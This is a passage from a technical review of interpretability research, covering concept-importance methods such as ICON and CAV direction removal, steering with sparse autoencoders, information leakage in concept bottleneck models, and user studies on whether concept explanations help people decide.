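| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (LEACE), disease data only | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Even the best method got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. It scored much higher for DeBERTa-v3 (0.88) than for GPT-4o (0.70), perhaps because the encoder it uses for matching resembles DeBERTa-v3. The eighth method, ConceptSHAP combined with TCAV, ranks concepts for a whole dataset. In two published examples, it identified only one of the three most important concepts.

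Edits by a language model had outperformed matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits that CEBaB uses as its reference. In LIBERTy, an editor also has to guess how the other concepts would change. For instance, the effect of gender on an applicant's predicted quality includes its effect through education. A model that ignored every mention of gender but used education would still show an effect of gender, so LIBERTy's reference measures more than reliance on the concept itself.

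The team also found that Llama and GPT-4o were generally less sensitive to race, gender and age than the trained models, and attributed this to the companies' efforts to reduce bias. But these two models had never seen the invented correlations in the training data, which could also explain the difference. In the nurse interviews, however, GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the five models to race.

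### Separating correlated concepts

Many users have neither pairs nor a reliable way to make them. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, therefore use ordinary labelled data but analyse all the concepts together. They measure how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class label.

In the first collection of cow and camel photos, the correlation between cows and grass is 0.8, so grass on its own explains 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the neuron's variance. The label "cow" explains all of it, so grass adds nothing and its importance is 0.

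For a whole layer, ICON uses partial least squares. This technique finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as strongly as possible, subtracts what they account for, and repeats. Within each pair of sums, ICON ranks the labels by weight and credits each one only with variance that the higher-ranked labels leave unexplained. It also reports the share of variance that no label explains. The ranking reduces false alarms but can hide a real effect. If a network relied mainly on the animal's shape and slightly on the grass, ICON would credit all the variance the two share to "cow".

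Rane and colleagues tested ICON on skin cancer classifiers by adding the outline of a microscope lens to some melanoma photos. As they increased the share of melanoma training photos with a lens from 0 to 90 per cent, the importance ICON assigned to the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43 per cent. They then tested the network trained without the lens on nine photo collections, across which the correlation between the lens and melanoma increased. ICON assigned the lens less than 1 per cent of the importance in the last two layers each time, while a probe assigned it up to 12 per cent and two kinds of CAV also assigned it substantial importance. The lens was visible in this network's early layers but disappeared from the later ones, so comparing layers can help show whether a network merely encodes a concept.

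In a second application, a network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. Retraining the network on a subset in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated lowered its accuracy to 53.3 per cent. This supports ICON's result, although the smaller training set may account for part of the fall.

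ICON still measures associations, not causal effects, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests. ICON also assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly, and it can't identify a concept that nobody has labelled.

### Removing a direction

Researchers can also intervene in the activations. To remove a concept, they replace each activation vector z with

z′ = z − [(z − r) · v] v,

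where v is the concept's CAV, scaled to length 1, and r is the average activation vector of inputs without the concept. All inputs then have the same value along v, so the later layers can't use differences in that direction.

If removing a direction changes the output, the output depended on that direction, but not necessarily on the concept it is named after. In the cow example, removing the "grass" direction sets the neuron to 0.1 for every photo, so the classifier can no longer tell cows from camels. One remedy is to learn the CAV from examples of a single class. Cows on grass and cows on sand have the same neuron value, so comparing them gives no "grass" direction to remove.

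If the concept is a known shortcut, removing its direction should make the network more accurate on inputs where the shortcut misleads. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested two methods based on CAVs. One removes the direction as above, with further training of the later layers. The other leaves the activations alone and trains the network to minimise

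classification error + λ(∇g(z) · v)²,

where g stands for the later layers. The second term penalises the same sensitivity that TCAV measures.

They compared these with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender helped develop. CFKD alters training images until the network's output changes. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If only the shortcut has changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original class.

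Most of the datasets had only 800 training images, and in the most biased versions the shortcut matched the class in 98 per cent of the images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a network that used only the shortcut would score 50 per cent.

| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Direction removed | Sensitivity penalised | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
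| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer or healthy tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| The same, with only one class tied to a colour | Colour cast from the hospital | 75.4% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Growing follicle or not | Size of the follicle | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

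Both CAV methods usually helped but rarely fixed the problem completely. They did little about gender, which a network has to infer from many facial features. On most of the networks, methods that don't use explanations helped less. However, on the tissue images with only one class tied to a colour, the best result (81.8 per cent) came from retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and colour. CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets, but its teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, which few users would have.

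The CAV methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these automatically by clustering attribution maps, and got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. With the automatic labels for the follicles, penalising sensitivity gave an accuracy of 68.8 per cent, lower than the uncorrected network's. Good settings were also hard to choose because the validation data for most datasets contained only two images of each rare combination.

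### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a direction to the activations, or sets a latent to a chosen strength, to test whether the output changes as one would expect from the feature's name. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting concepts and steering towards them in two versions of Gemma 2, a family of Google language models. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE latents. A language model wrote 144 training texts per concept for the methods that learn from examples.

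The detection test included difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the models answered general instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A single 0 makes the score 0, so an answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly gets no credit for containing the concept.

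Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Detection worked best with methods such as taking the difference between the average activation vectors of texts with and without the concept. SAEs were not competitive on either task. A new method that trains one direction jointly for both tasks was competitive on both.

An SAE can fail this test because its latents don't affect the output or because their labels are wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, examined the labels. They took posts that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the latents that were active in posts with that tag but rarely in others. They dropped latents that scored poorly on a proxy for steering ability, kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, and tuned the steering strength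 for each.

With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but remained behind prompting. Latents that the team selected only for how well they matched the tags also steered surprisingly well. Kulkarni and colleagues, by contrast, found only a weak link between clear names and steerability in an image model. But choosing the 50 best pairs is easier than steering towards 500 concepts fixed in advance, so the result shows only that some well-labelled latents can control a model. An SAE may still lack a usable latent for a concept that a user wants.

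Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction when someone adds it, but not that they use it on ordinary inputs, where its strength may be much lower.

### Vectors that drive a task and vectors that track a concept

The part of a language model that represents a concept most consistently may not be the part that produces the answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied prompts that show a relation through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". The prompts covered seven relations, including opposites and synonyms, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

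One method finds the attention heads that drive the answer. It breaks the relation in a prompt by replacing some words, for example "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", then inserts each head's average output from intact prompts and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises. The sum of the outputs of the most effective heads is called a function vector. A second method finds the heads that track the relation by looking for those whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts have the same relation, whatever the format. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a concept vector, which is not the same as a CAV.

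The two groups of heads lay in similar layers but hardly overlapped. Depending on the model, the top 20 heads of each group had between zero and four in common. For the same relation, the function vector from open questions was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple choice, so the vectors depended strongly on the format.

Function vectors and concept vectors had different effects when used for steering. One prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French and ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The function vector for opposites from English prompts raised this probability by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French opposites instead, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly promoted an opening bracket. The concept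 vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when taken from English prompts, 54 from French prompts and 35 from multiple-choice prompts.

Concept vectors transferred better between formats, but their effect was usually smaller when the formats matched. They also had hardly any effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads that produce them may recognise a relation while the other heads carry it out, or may be a backup that the model rarely needs. If there is a backup, removing a direction could leave the output unchanged even though the direction can affect it.

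### What networks guarantee by design

A concept bottleneck model without a side channel relies on its concept values by construction, but not necessarily on every one of them. If its label predictor is linear and the weights for "grass" are all zero, changing the "grass" value has no effect on the answer.

The guarantee covers the concept values, but it doesn't ensure that each value measures only the concept it is named after. A neuron named "horns" might respond partly to grass, because the cows in the training photos usually stood on it. Replacing the grass with sand would then lower the value of "horns" and could change the answer, even if the weights for "grass" were zero. Prototype networks have the same limit. The user still has to change the grass in the photo to find out whether such a network relies on it.

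## Whether the decision uses information outside the named features

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from its concept values, but a concept value can carry more than the concept. Suppose a model has to tell tigers from zebras, and its only concept is "striped". Every animal in the photos has stripes, so the true value is always 1 and gives no clue to the species. However, the model predicts 0.91 for tigers and 0.97 for zebras. A user reads both values as "striped", while the label predictor computes

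zebra score − tiger score = 100 × (value − 0.94).

The result is −3 for tigers and 3 for zebras, so the model gets every photo right. Its explanation, "zebra, because striped", doesn't account for this, since the tigers have stripes too. The model distinguishes the species by the small difference between 0.91 and 0.97, which is an example of leakage.

Joint training can produce such a code because it adds little to the concept error and greatly reduces the species error. With the usual logarithmic error, predicting 0.91 and 0.97 instead of 1 adds about 0.06 to the average concept error, while the species error falls from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.05. A truthful correction then makes the answer wrong. If a user confirms that a tiger is striped and sets the value to 1, the difference in scores becomes 6 and the answer changes to "zebra".

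Sequential training can have the same result if the concept predictor is less certain about one species, because the label predictor learns from the predicted values. Independent training is safer because the label predictor trains only on zeros and ones.

### Measuring leakage

Two papers from 2021 drew attention to the problem, according to Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that a model can predict a concept accurately even when it relies on features that don't belong to that concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when concept values are probabilities or other graded numbers, the label predictor can use information in those values about other concepts or about the answer.

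Later work measures leakage with mutual information. I(A; B) is the average amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the predicted value and Y the answer, the excess information is

concept-task leakage = I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage = I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

If half the photos show tigers and half show zebras, the true value of "striped" carries 0 bits about the species and the predicted value carries 1 bit, so the concept-task leakage is 1 bit. The predicted value also reveals whether the animal has hooves, so the inter-concept leakage is also 1 bit. Researchers can only estimate these quantities for real networks. Subtracting one amount of information from the other can also hide leakage, because a poor concept predictor may lose as much information about its own concept as it gains about the answer.

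In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) estimated both kinds of leakage on artificial data with a known rule. The task was to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by features such as the shape of the head, mouth and feet. For the feet, the rule used only whether they were pointed or flat, but the list of concepts named only the six foot shapes in the training data. In the test, 40 per cent of the robots had one of four new foot shapes. To estimate inter-concept leakage, the team compared two predicted concepts instead of a predicted concept and a true one.

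| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% | 84.3% |

The leakage figures come from a single training run, while the accuracies are averages over ten runs. For the last column, the team supplied the true value of every concept for the robots whose answers seemed most likely to change.

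The concept embedding model and the probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors, leaked most. The energy-based CBM scored almost zero because, until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the answer directly from its encoding of the picture and outputs the concepts separately. Its concept values therefore do not have to carry extra information. It was also the least accurate design before corrections, and correcting a single concept lowered its accuracy further, to 72.5 per cent. Leakage measures examine the contents of the concept values, so they miss a decision that bypasses those values.

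### Why random concepts can match real ones

When a model has many concepts, it can decode the answer from them even if their names have nothing to do with the task. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, z₁ and z₂, and the score that separates the classes is z₁ − z₂. Two random "concepts" have the directions (1, 2) and (3, 1), so their values are

a = z₁ + 2z₂

b = 3z₁ + z₂.

The label predictor can recover the score exactly as −0.8a + 0.6b. For z = (2, 1), a is 4 and b is 7, so the score is −3.2 + 4.2 = 1, the same as 2 − 1. In general, with d random directions in a d-dimensional space, a linear label predictor can almost always reproduce any weighted sum of the original entries.

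*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) states the proposition that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in d dimensions, a number of random concepts proportional to d preserves the separation with high probability. In practice, fewer than d can be enough for high accuracy. With CLIP's 512-dimensional image vectors, 64 phrases drawn at random from a dictionary gave 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes.

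Wang and Paschke propose replacing the single list of concepts with a tree. One fork might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one cats from dogs, each using its own short list. A tree with m forks needs about m times as many random concepts, because each fork must separate its own groups. The table compares accuracy for the same total number of concepts, 60 for CIFAR-10 and about two per class for the other collections. The chosen concepts for the single list come from Yang and colleagues' method, which uses a language model to propose candidates.

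| Photos | Single list, random | Single list, chosen | Tree, random | Tree, chosen | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% | 75.3% |

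On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a single list of carefully chosen concepts raised accuracy by less than two points over random phrases. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore hardly any evidence that a model uses its concepts as their names suggest. On bird images, the chosen concepts raised accuracy by 13 points, so their content clearly mattered.

The tree depended more on its concepts, and it used about 7 of them for a CIFAR-10 prediction instead of 57. The tree also prevented some absurd explanations. A model with a single list used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify a cat, while the tree used such concepts only for vehicles. But the tree's gain over random phrases was larger partly because random phrases did worse in the tree, where each fork has fewer phrases from which to decode the answer. Using fewer concepts also doesn't make their values accurate. For a photo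 of a belted kingfisher, the tree relied on "orange streaks" that the bird did not have.

### Restricting what a concept value can carry

The simplest remedy is to round each concept prediction to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. In the tiger example, both species then have the value 1, so the label predictor cannot distinguish them. These hard concepts can still leak information through prediction errors. If the concept predictor wrongly gave every tiger a 0, the rounded values would separate the species perfectly.

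Almudévar and colleagues instead add a term to the training objective that discourages each concept neuron from carrying anything beyond its concept. Their minimal CBM minimises

classification error + β × concept errors + γ × Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)².

Here zⱼ is the value of concept neuron j before a squashing function turns it into a probability. The target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The probabilities 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to values of about 2.3 and 3.5, and the new term pulls both towards 3. Training also adds random noise to each value, so the label predictor cannot rely on small differences.

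The added term limits I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information about the input X that the neuron carries beyond its concept. This applies the information bottleneck, a general principle of keeping only the information a representation needs for one purpose.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties off the list of concepts and measured how much the concept neurons reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the named concepts revealed. In one set of artificial scenes, the task was to name an object's shape. The neurons of an ordinary CBM removed 18 per cent of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and wall, and 21 per cent of the uncertainty about the orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. With a strong penalty, both figures fell to zero.

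The method worked much less well on photos. On CIFAR-10, even a strong penalty reduced the figure only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent. A low figure can also be misleading. In the artificial scenes, the figure for colours was 2.5 per cent with a weak penalty, but the model still named every shape correctly. The strongly penalised model named only 30 per cent of them correctly. The weakly penalised model's neurons evidently still carried the shape, which this measure did not cover.

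The next table shows accuracy on three photo collections, where the models received only some of the available concepts. Both hard designs also model how the concepts depend on one another.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.1% | 77.4% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary CBM | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Hard concepts, autoregressive | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
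| Hard concepts, stochastic | 62.3% | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

Compared with an ordinary CBM, the loss was at most 1.4 points with a weak penalty and 2.4 to 4.1 points with a strong one. Results with hard concepts varied more, from a small gain on the animals to a loss of 11.5 points on CIFAR-10.

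Restricting the concept values also made corrections more reliable. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased an ordinary CBM's error, as in the tiger example, but hard concepts reduced this problem. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty improved most when users corrected some but not all of the concepts. On the animals, where all the designs leaked little, corrections helped every design about equally.

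### The argument for letting information through

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections useless, but rejects the conclusion that designers should eliminate it. A list of concepts is usually incomplete, and an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere. He therefore distinguishes benign leakage, which meets two conditions. The part of the representation outside the concepts, R, must supply what the concepts C lack about the answer:

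I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The information that a concept contributes to the answer must also lie in the part that a correction overwrites. Otherwise the label predictor could still use the old value from elsewhere.

His main example is a hybrid CBM for birds with 22 named attributes and a side channel of 500 unnamed neurons. With ordinary joint training, corrections to this model had almost no effect. He then added a second classification error to the training objective, computed after replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values. Because the named neurons are always right in that calculation, the label predictor learns to use them, and the side channel supplies the remaining information.

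After this change, accuracy rose as the model received more corrections. Before any corrections, it was 73.3 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained concept bottleneck model without a side channel. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well.

The extra term doesn't rule out the side channel duplicating a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes, but does not prove, that networks avoid duplication because they tend to learn simpler solutions. As some support, he trained a network without any direct concept error. He chose one neuron per concept and set those neurons to the true concept values when computing the second classification error. The neurons came to track their concepts fairly well, and correcting their values improved the network's answers.

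He also compared the concepts behind the decisions by listing the five neurons with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in the hybrid model and the independent one, almost as many as in two independent models with different random starts (4.5). Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that the hybrid model uses the concepts much as a model without leakage does.

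That conclusion is too strong, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The difference in accuracy means the hybrid model was right on at least a quarter of the photos the independent model got wrong. For those photos, a list of the top five attributes may leave out what decided the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when the concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But a model without leakage does compute every answer from its concept values. It lacks the information to be right more often. The choice is therefore between a less accurate model whose last step a user can follow completely and a more accurate one whose last step is partly hidden.

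Information outside the named features matters most when new data differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can make corrections much less effective then and can encourage shortcuts, though he regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general. The robot experiment shows how relying on this extra information can fail. The concept embedding model's vectors encoded whether an unfamiliar foot was pointed or flat, and a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet identified this with at least 99 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on familiar feet was right only 30 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and the label predictor had also learned only from familiar feet. Even with perfect corrections, none of the four designs outperformed an ordinary network, which scored 88 per cent.

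### A test with the model's own answers

To test whether models depend on the graded part of their concept values, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" them with their own predictions, rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept counts as present or absent, so a model that uses only the named concepts should give the same answers.

An ordinary CBM trained on the true concepts of the robot rule passed the test. On the robots selected for correction, replacing its graded concept values with its own answers did not change its accuracy, and replacing them with the true values raised it by 25 points. A label-free CBM, whose concept labels came from CLIP, lost 11 points with its own answers and 15 with the true values, so most of its loss came from discarding the graded values rather than from the new information.

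The team also gave true concept values to models trained on real photos. With concepts labelled by clinicians, accuracy in recognising melanoma rose from 69.0 to 83.8 per cent when every concept was correct. With label-free concepts, it fell from 69.7 to 60.0 per cent after up to two corrections and ended at 68.8 after all of them. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent, although this figure comes from one run. The model with human labels started much lower, at 39.6 per cent, but rose to 70.6.

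### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector z from its latents, but the reconstruction ẑ differs from z. The error z − ẑ is not part of any latent, so it has no name. If the network uses this error, an explanation in terms of latents omits part of the basis for the decision, just as a list of concepts omits information that passes through a side channel.

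The trained autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments left 15 per cent of the variance of the activations unexplained. Variance is an average of squared distances, so the typical error is √0.15, or about 39 per cent, of the typical distance between an activation vector and the average activation vector.

The size of the error doesn't show how much it matters, because the later layers may ignore some directions and respond strongly to others. Researchers therefore replace z with ẑ, run the rest of the network and record how much worse its output becomes. For a language model, they often report

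loss recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the normal error in predicting the next token, L̂ the error with the rebuilt vectors, and L₀ the error when they set the layer's activations to zero.

Suppose the log loss is 3.0 with the layer's original activations, 3.3 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and 9.0 with the layer zeroed. The autoencoder then recovers 5.7 / 6.0, or 95 per cent, of the loss. But zeroing a layer raises the loss so much that nearly any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The increase from 3.0 to 3.3 means that the probability of the right token falls by about a quarter on average (taking the geometric mean).

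For images, the loss of accuracy is easier to interpret. FaCT, which has a built-in autoencoder, lost less than 3 points on ImageNet because it computes its answer only from the latents. When researchers use an autoencoder to study an existing network, they usually leave the original activations in place, so the network can still use everything the latents omit.

Adding latents or letting more of them be active reduces the error, but it also makes the explanation longer.

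### The price of a tight bottleneck

When the concepts nearly determine the answer, a tight bottleneck currently lowers accuracy by a few points. The minimal CBM with a strong penalty scored 1.6 points lower than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 2.9 lower on the animals and 3.9 lower on the birds. On four collections, the trees scored 3 to 6 points lower than a classifier that used CLIP's vectors directly, and on the human actions they scored 10 points lower. De Santis and colleagues' models lost similar amounts of accuracy.

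Blocking unnamed information lowers accuracy much more when important concepts are missing. In the comparison with 22 bird attributes, closing the side channel lowered accuracy by 26 points. In another of Almudévar and colleagues' sets of artificial images, the named concepts revealed little about an object's shape, and a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent. Better training cannot recover such a loss because the concepts lack the necessary information, so the builder has to add concepts or let unnamed information through.

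## Whether people understand or decide better

Builders who accept the lower accuracy of a tight bottleneck usually do so because they expect its explanations to help people. Experiments that test this measure four different things. Suppose a bird classifier fails to detect the stripes on a Savannah sparrow's chest and outputs "Le Conte's sparrow", a similar species. The user sees the photo, the answer and the list of detected concepts. Some experiments measure whether the user likes this explanation. Others test whether the user can work out the model's answer from the concepts, or whether the user notices that the stripes are missing from the list and doubts the answer. The most practical ones measure whether the user's own final answer is correct.

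Success at one of these does not imply success at another. For example, a user who finds the list clear and correctly predicts the model's answer may still misidentify the bird by adopting that answer when it is wrong.

A test of whether concepts improve people's decisions needs a comparison group that sees the model's answer without the concepts. People who see both may do better than unaided people simply because the answer is usually right.

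### Emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments that included an unaided group and a label-only group. They recruited people in the UK online and analysed 6,959 answers from 705 of them. In the first experiment, participants decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, they distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows after seeing three example photos of each.

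Each participant classified ten items without feedback, and the model got eight of the ten right. There were four levels of support: no model, the model's answer alone, the answer with fixed concepts, and the answer with concepts that participants could switch on or off to see whether the answer changed. Each model used only six concepts, because Ramaswamy and colleagues had suggested that people find long lists impractical. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the sparrow concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat".

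| Participants' accuracy | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Changeable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows that the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

In both experiments, people given concepts were significantly more accurate than unaided people. With emails, the label alone accounted for five of the seven points gained. With sparrows, concepts produced significant gains, while the label alone produced a smaller gain that was not significant. This difference in significance does not show that concepts are better than a label, and the direct comparison found no significant difference in overall accuracy in either experiment.

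Concepts seemed to help people notice the model's errors on the emails. When the model was wrong, participants given fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for those given only the label. This difference was only just significant, and it is based on six emails and fewer than 200 answers per group. Participants given changeable concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails.

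With sparrows, by contrast, concepts mainly helped people accept the model's correct answers. The published averages imply that on photos the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right about half the time and unaided people about 70 per cent of the time. This difference was not statistically significant.

The people left in the unaided sparrow group may also have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it was. The team excluded 38 per cent of the participants in this experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group.

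### What people did with changeable concepts

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Overall, though, participants changed a larger share of the concepts that the model had got wrong than of those it had got right. The shares were 33 and 5 per cent with sparrows, and 22 and 9 per cent with emails.

Changing concepts made no significant difference to accuracy on the emails. On the sparrows, participants were right 88 per cent of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79 per cent when they changed none. When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never changed a concept, accuracy among the rest rose to 86 per cent, significantly above the label-only group's 79 per cent.

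However, this exclusion undoes the random assignment, because the label-only group still includes people who would have been just as passive. The team concedes that the more active participants may have been more motivated, but doubts that this explains the whole gain, since the same exclusion did not improve results comparably with emails. The result is also fragile, with a p-value of 0.049.

Average trust in the model did not differ significantly between the three groups it assisted. But in both experiments, people who changed concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Seeing its mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it. Confidence rose only with sparrows, where people who could change concepts were more confident than unaided people.

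Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people actively use them. Consistent with the second condition, two annotators initially agreed on 90 per cent of the concept labels for the sparrows but only 74 per cent for the emails. But the sparrow task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts, so comparing the two experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

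Models with more accurate concepts might also have helped people more. In a test on 1,000 emails, the model detected only 7 per cent of the requests to open an attachment. The sparrow model's "crested head" concept came from labels for a brown crown, which the team had renamed for participants.

### Skin doctors and card players

Professionals may use concepts differently from people recruited online. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin photos using a concept bottleneck model. Each photo showed a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The model was right on seven of the ten, and participants could adjust its concepts with sliders.

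They were right 78 per cent of the time. There was no unaided or label-only group, so this figure does not show whether the model helped them.

The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66 per cent of the time on photos where they changed a concept, compared with 82 per cent on the others. Furby and colleagues take this to suggest that changing concepts helps people avoid trusting the model too much. It is just as plausible that the doctors changed concepts because they already doubted the diagnosis.

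The experiment also tested whether corrections by real experts improve a bottleneck's predictions as Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections did. The doctors' changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but they did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate overall. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model gives weight to different concepts than the doctors do.

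In a second experiment, 104 lay people played the card game Blackjack while a model suggested moves. The team divided them into eight groups of 13, which differed in the model's accuracy and the explanations shown. Players who saw concepts as well as suggested moves chose the right move more often than players in the two groups that saw only the moves (p = 0.042). This test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

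Players who changed concepts agreed with the model more often but did not play significantly better, which suggests that some of their added trust was misplaced. Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups and the sliders, which let players give intermediate values to facts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's cards add up to 10. With such small groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

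### Judging a prototype network's answers

For prototype networks, researchers have mostly tested whether people can predict the model's output and notice its errors. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, recruited 50 people for each of 19 experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet.

In one task, participants saw a photo of a bird with an explanation of the model's answer and judged whether the answer was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the answer they thought was right, so random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The team hid the species names so that participants would rely on the explanations.

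| Method | Right answers that people believed | Wrong answers that people believed | Right answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photos that the models classified correctly. For every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong answers. An explanation can therefore make a mistake convincing. However, the experiment had no comparison group without explanations, so it cannot show how much of this belief the explanations caused.

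A likely reason for ProtoTree's low score is that people do not see the similarities that the network computes. Participants' similarity ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's (0.06) and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. Difficulty with decision trees is a less likely explanation. Participants scored 86.5 per cent on questions about a simple tree, and although ProtoTree's full tree has 511 forks, they had to judge only the last two on the path.

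Participants still liked having explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars. They rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and slightly lower after learning their scores.

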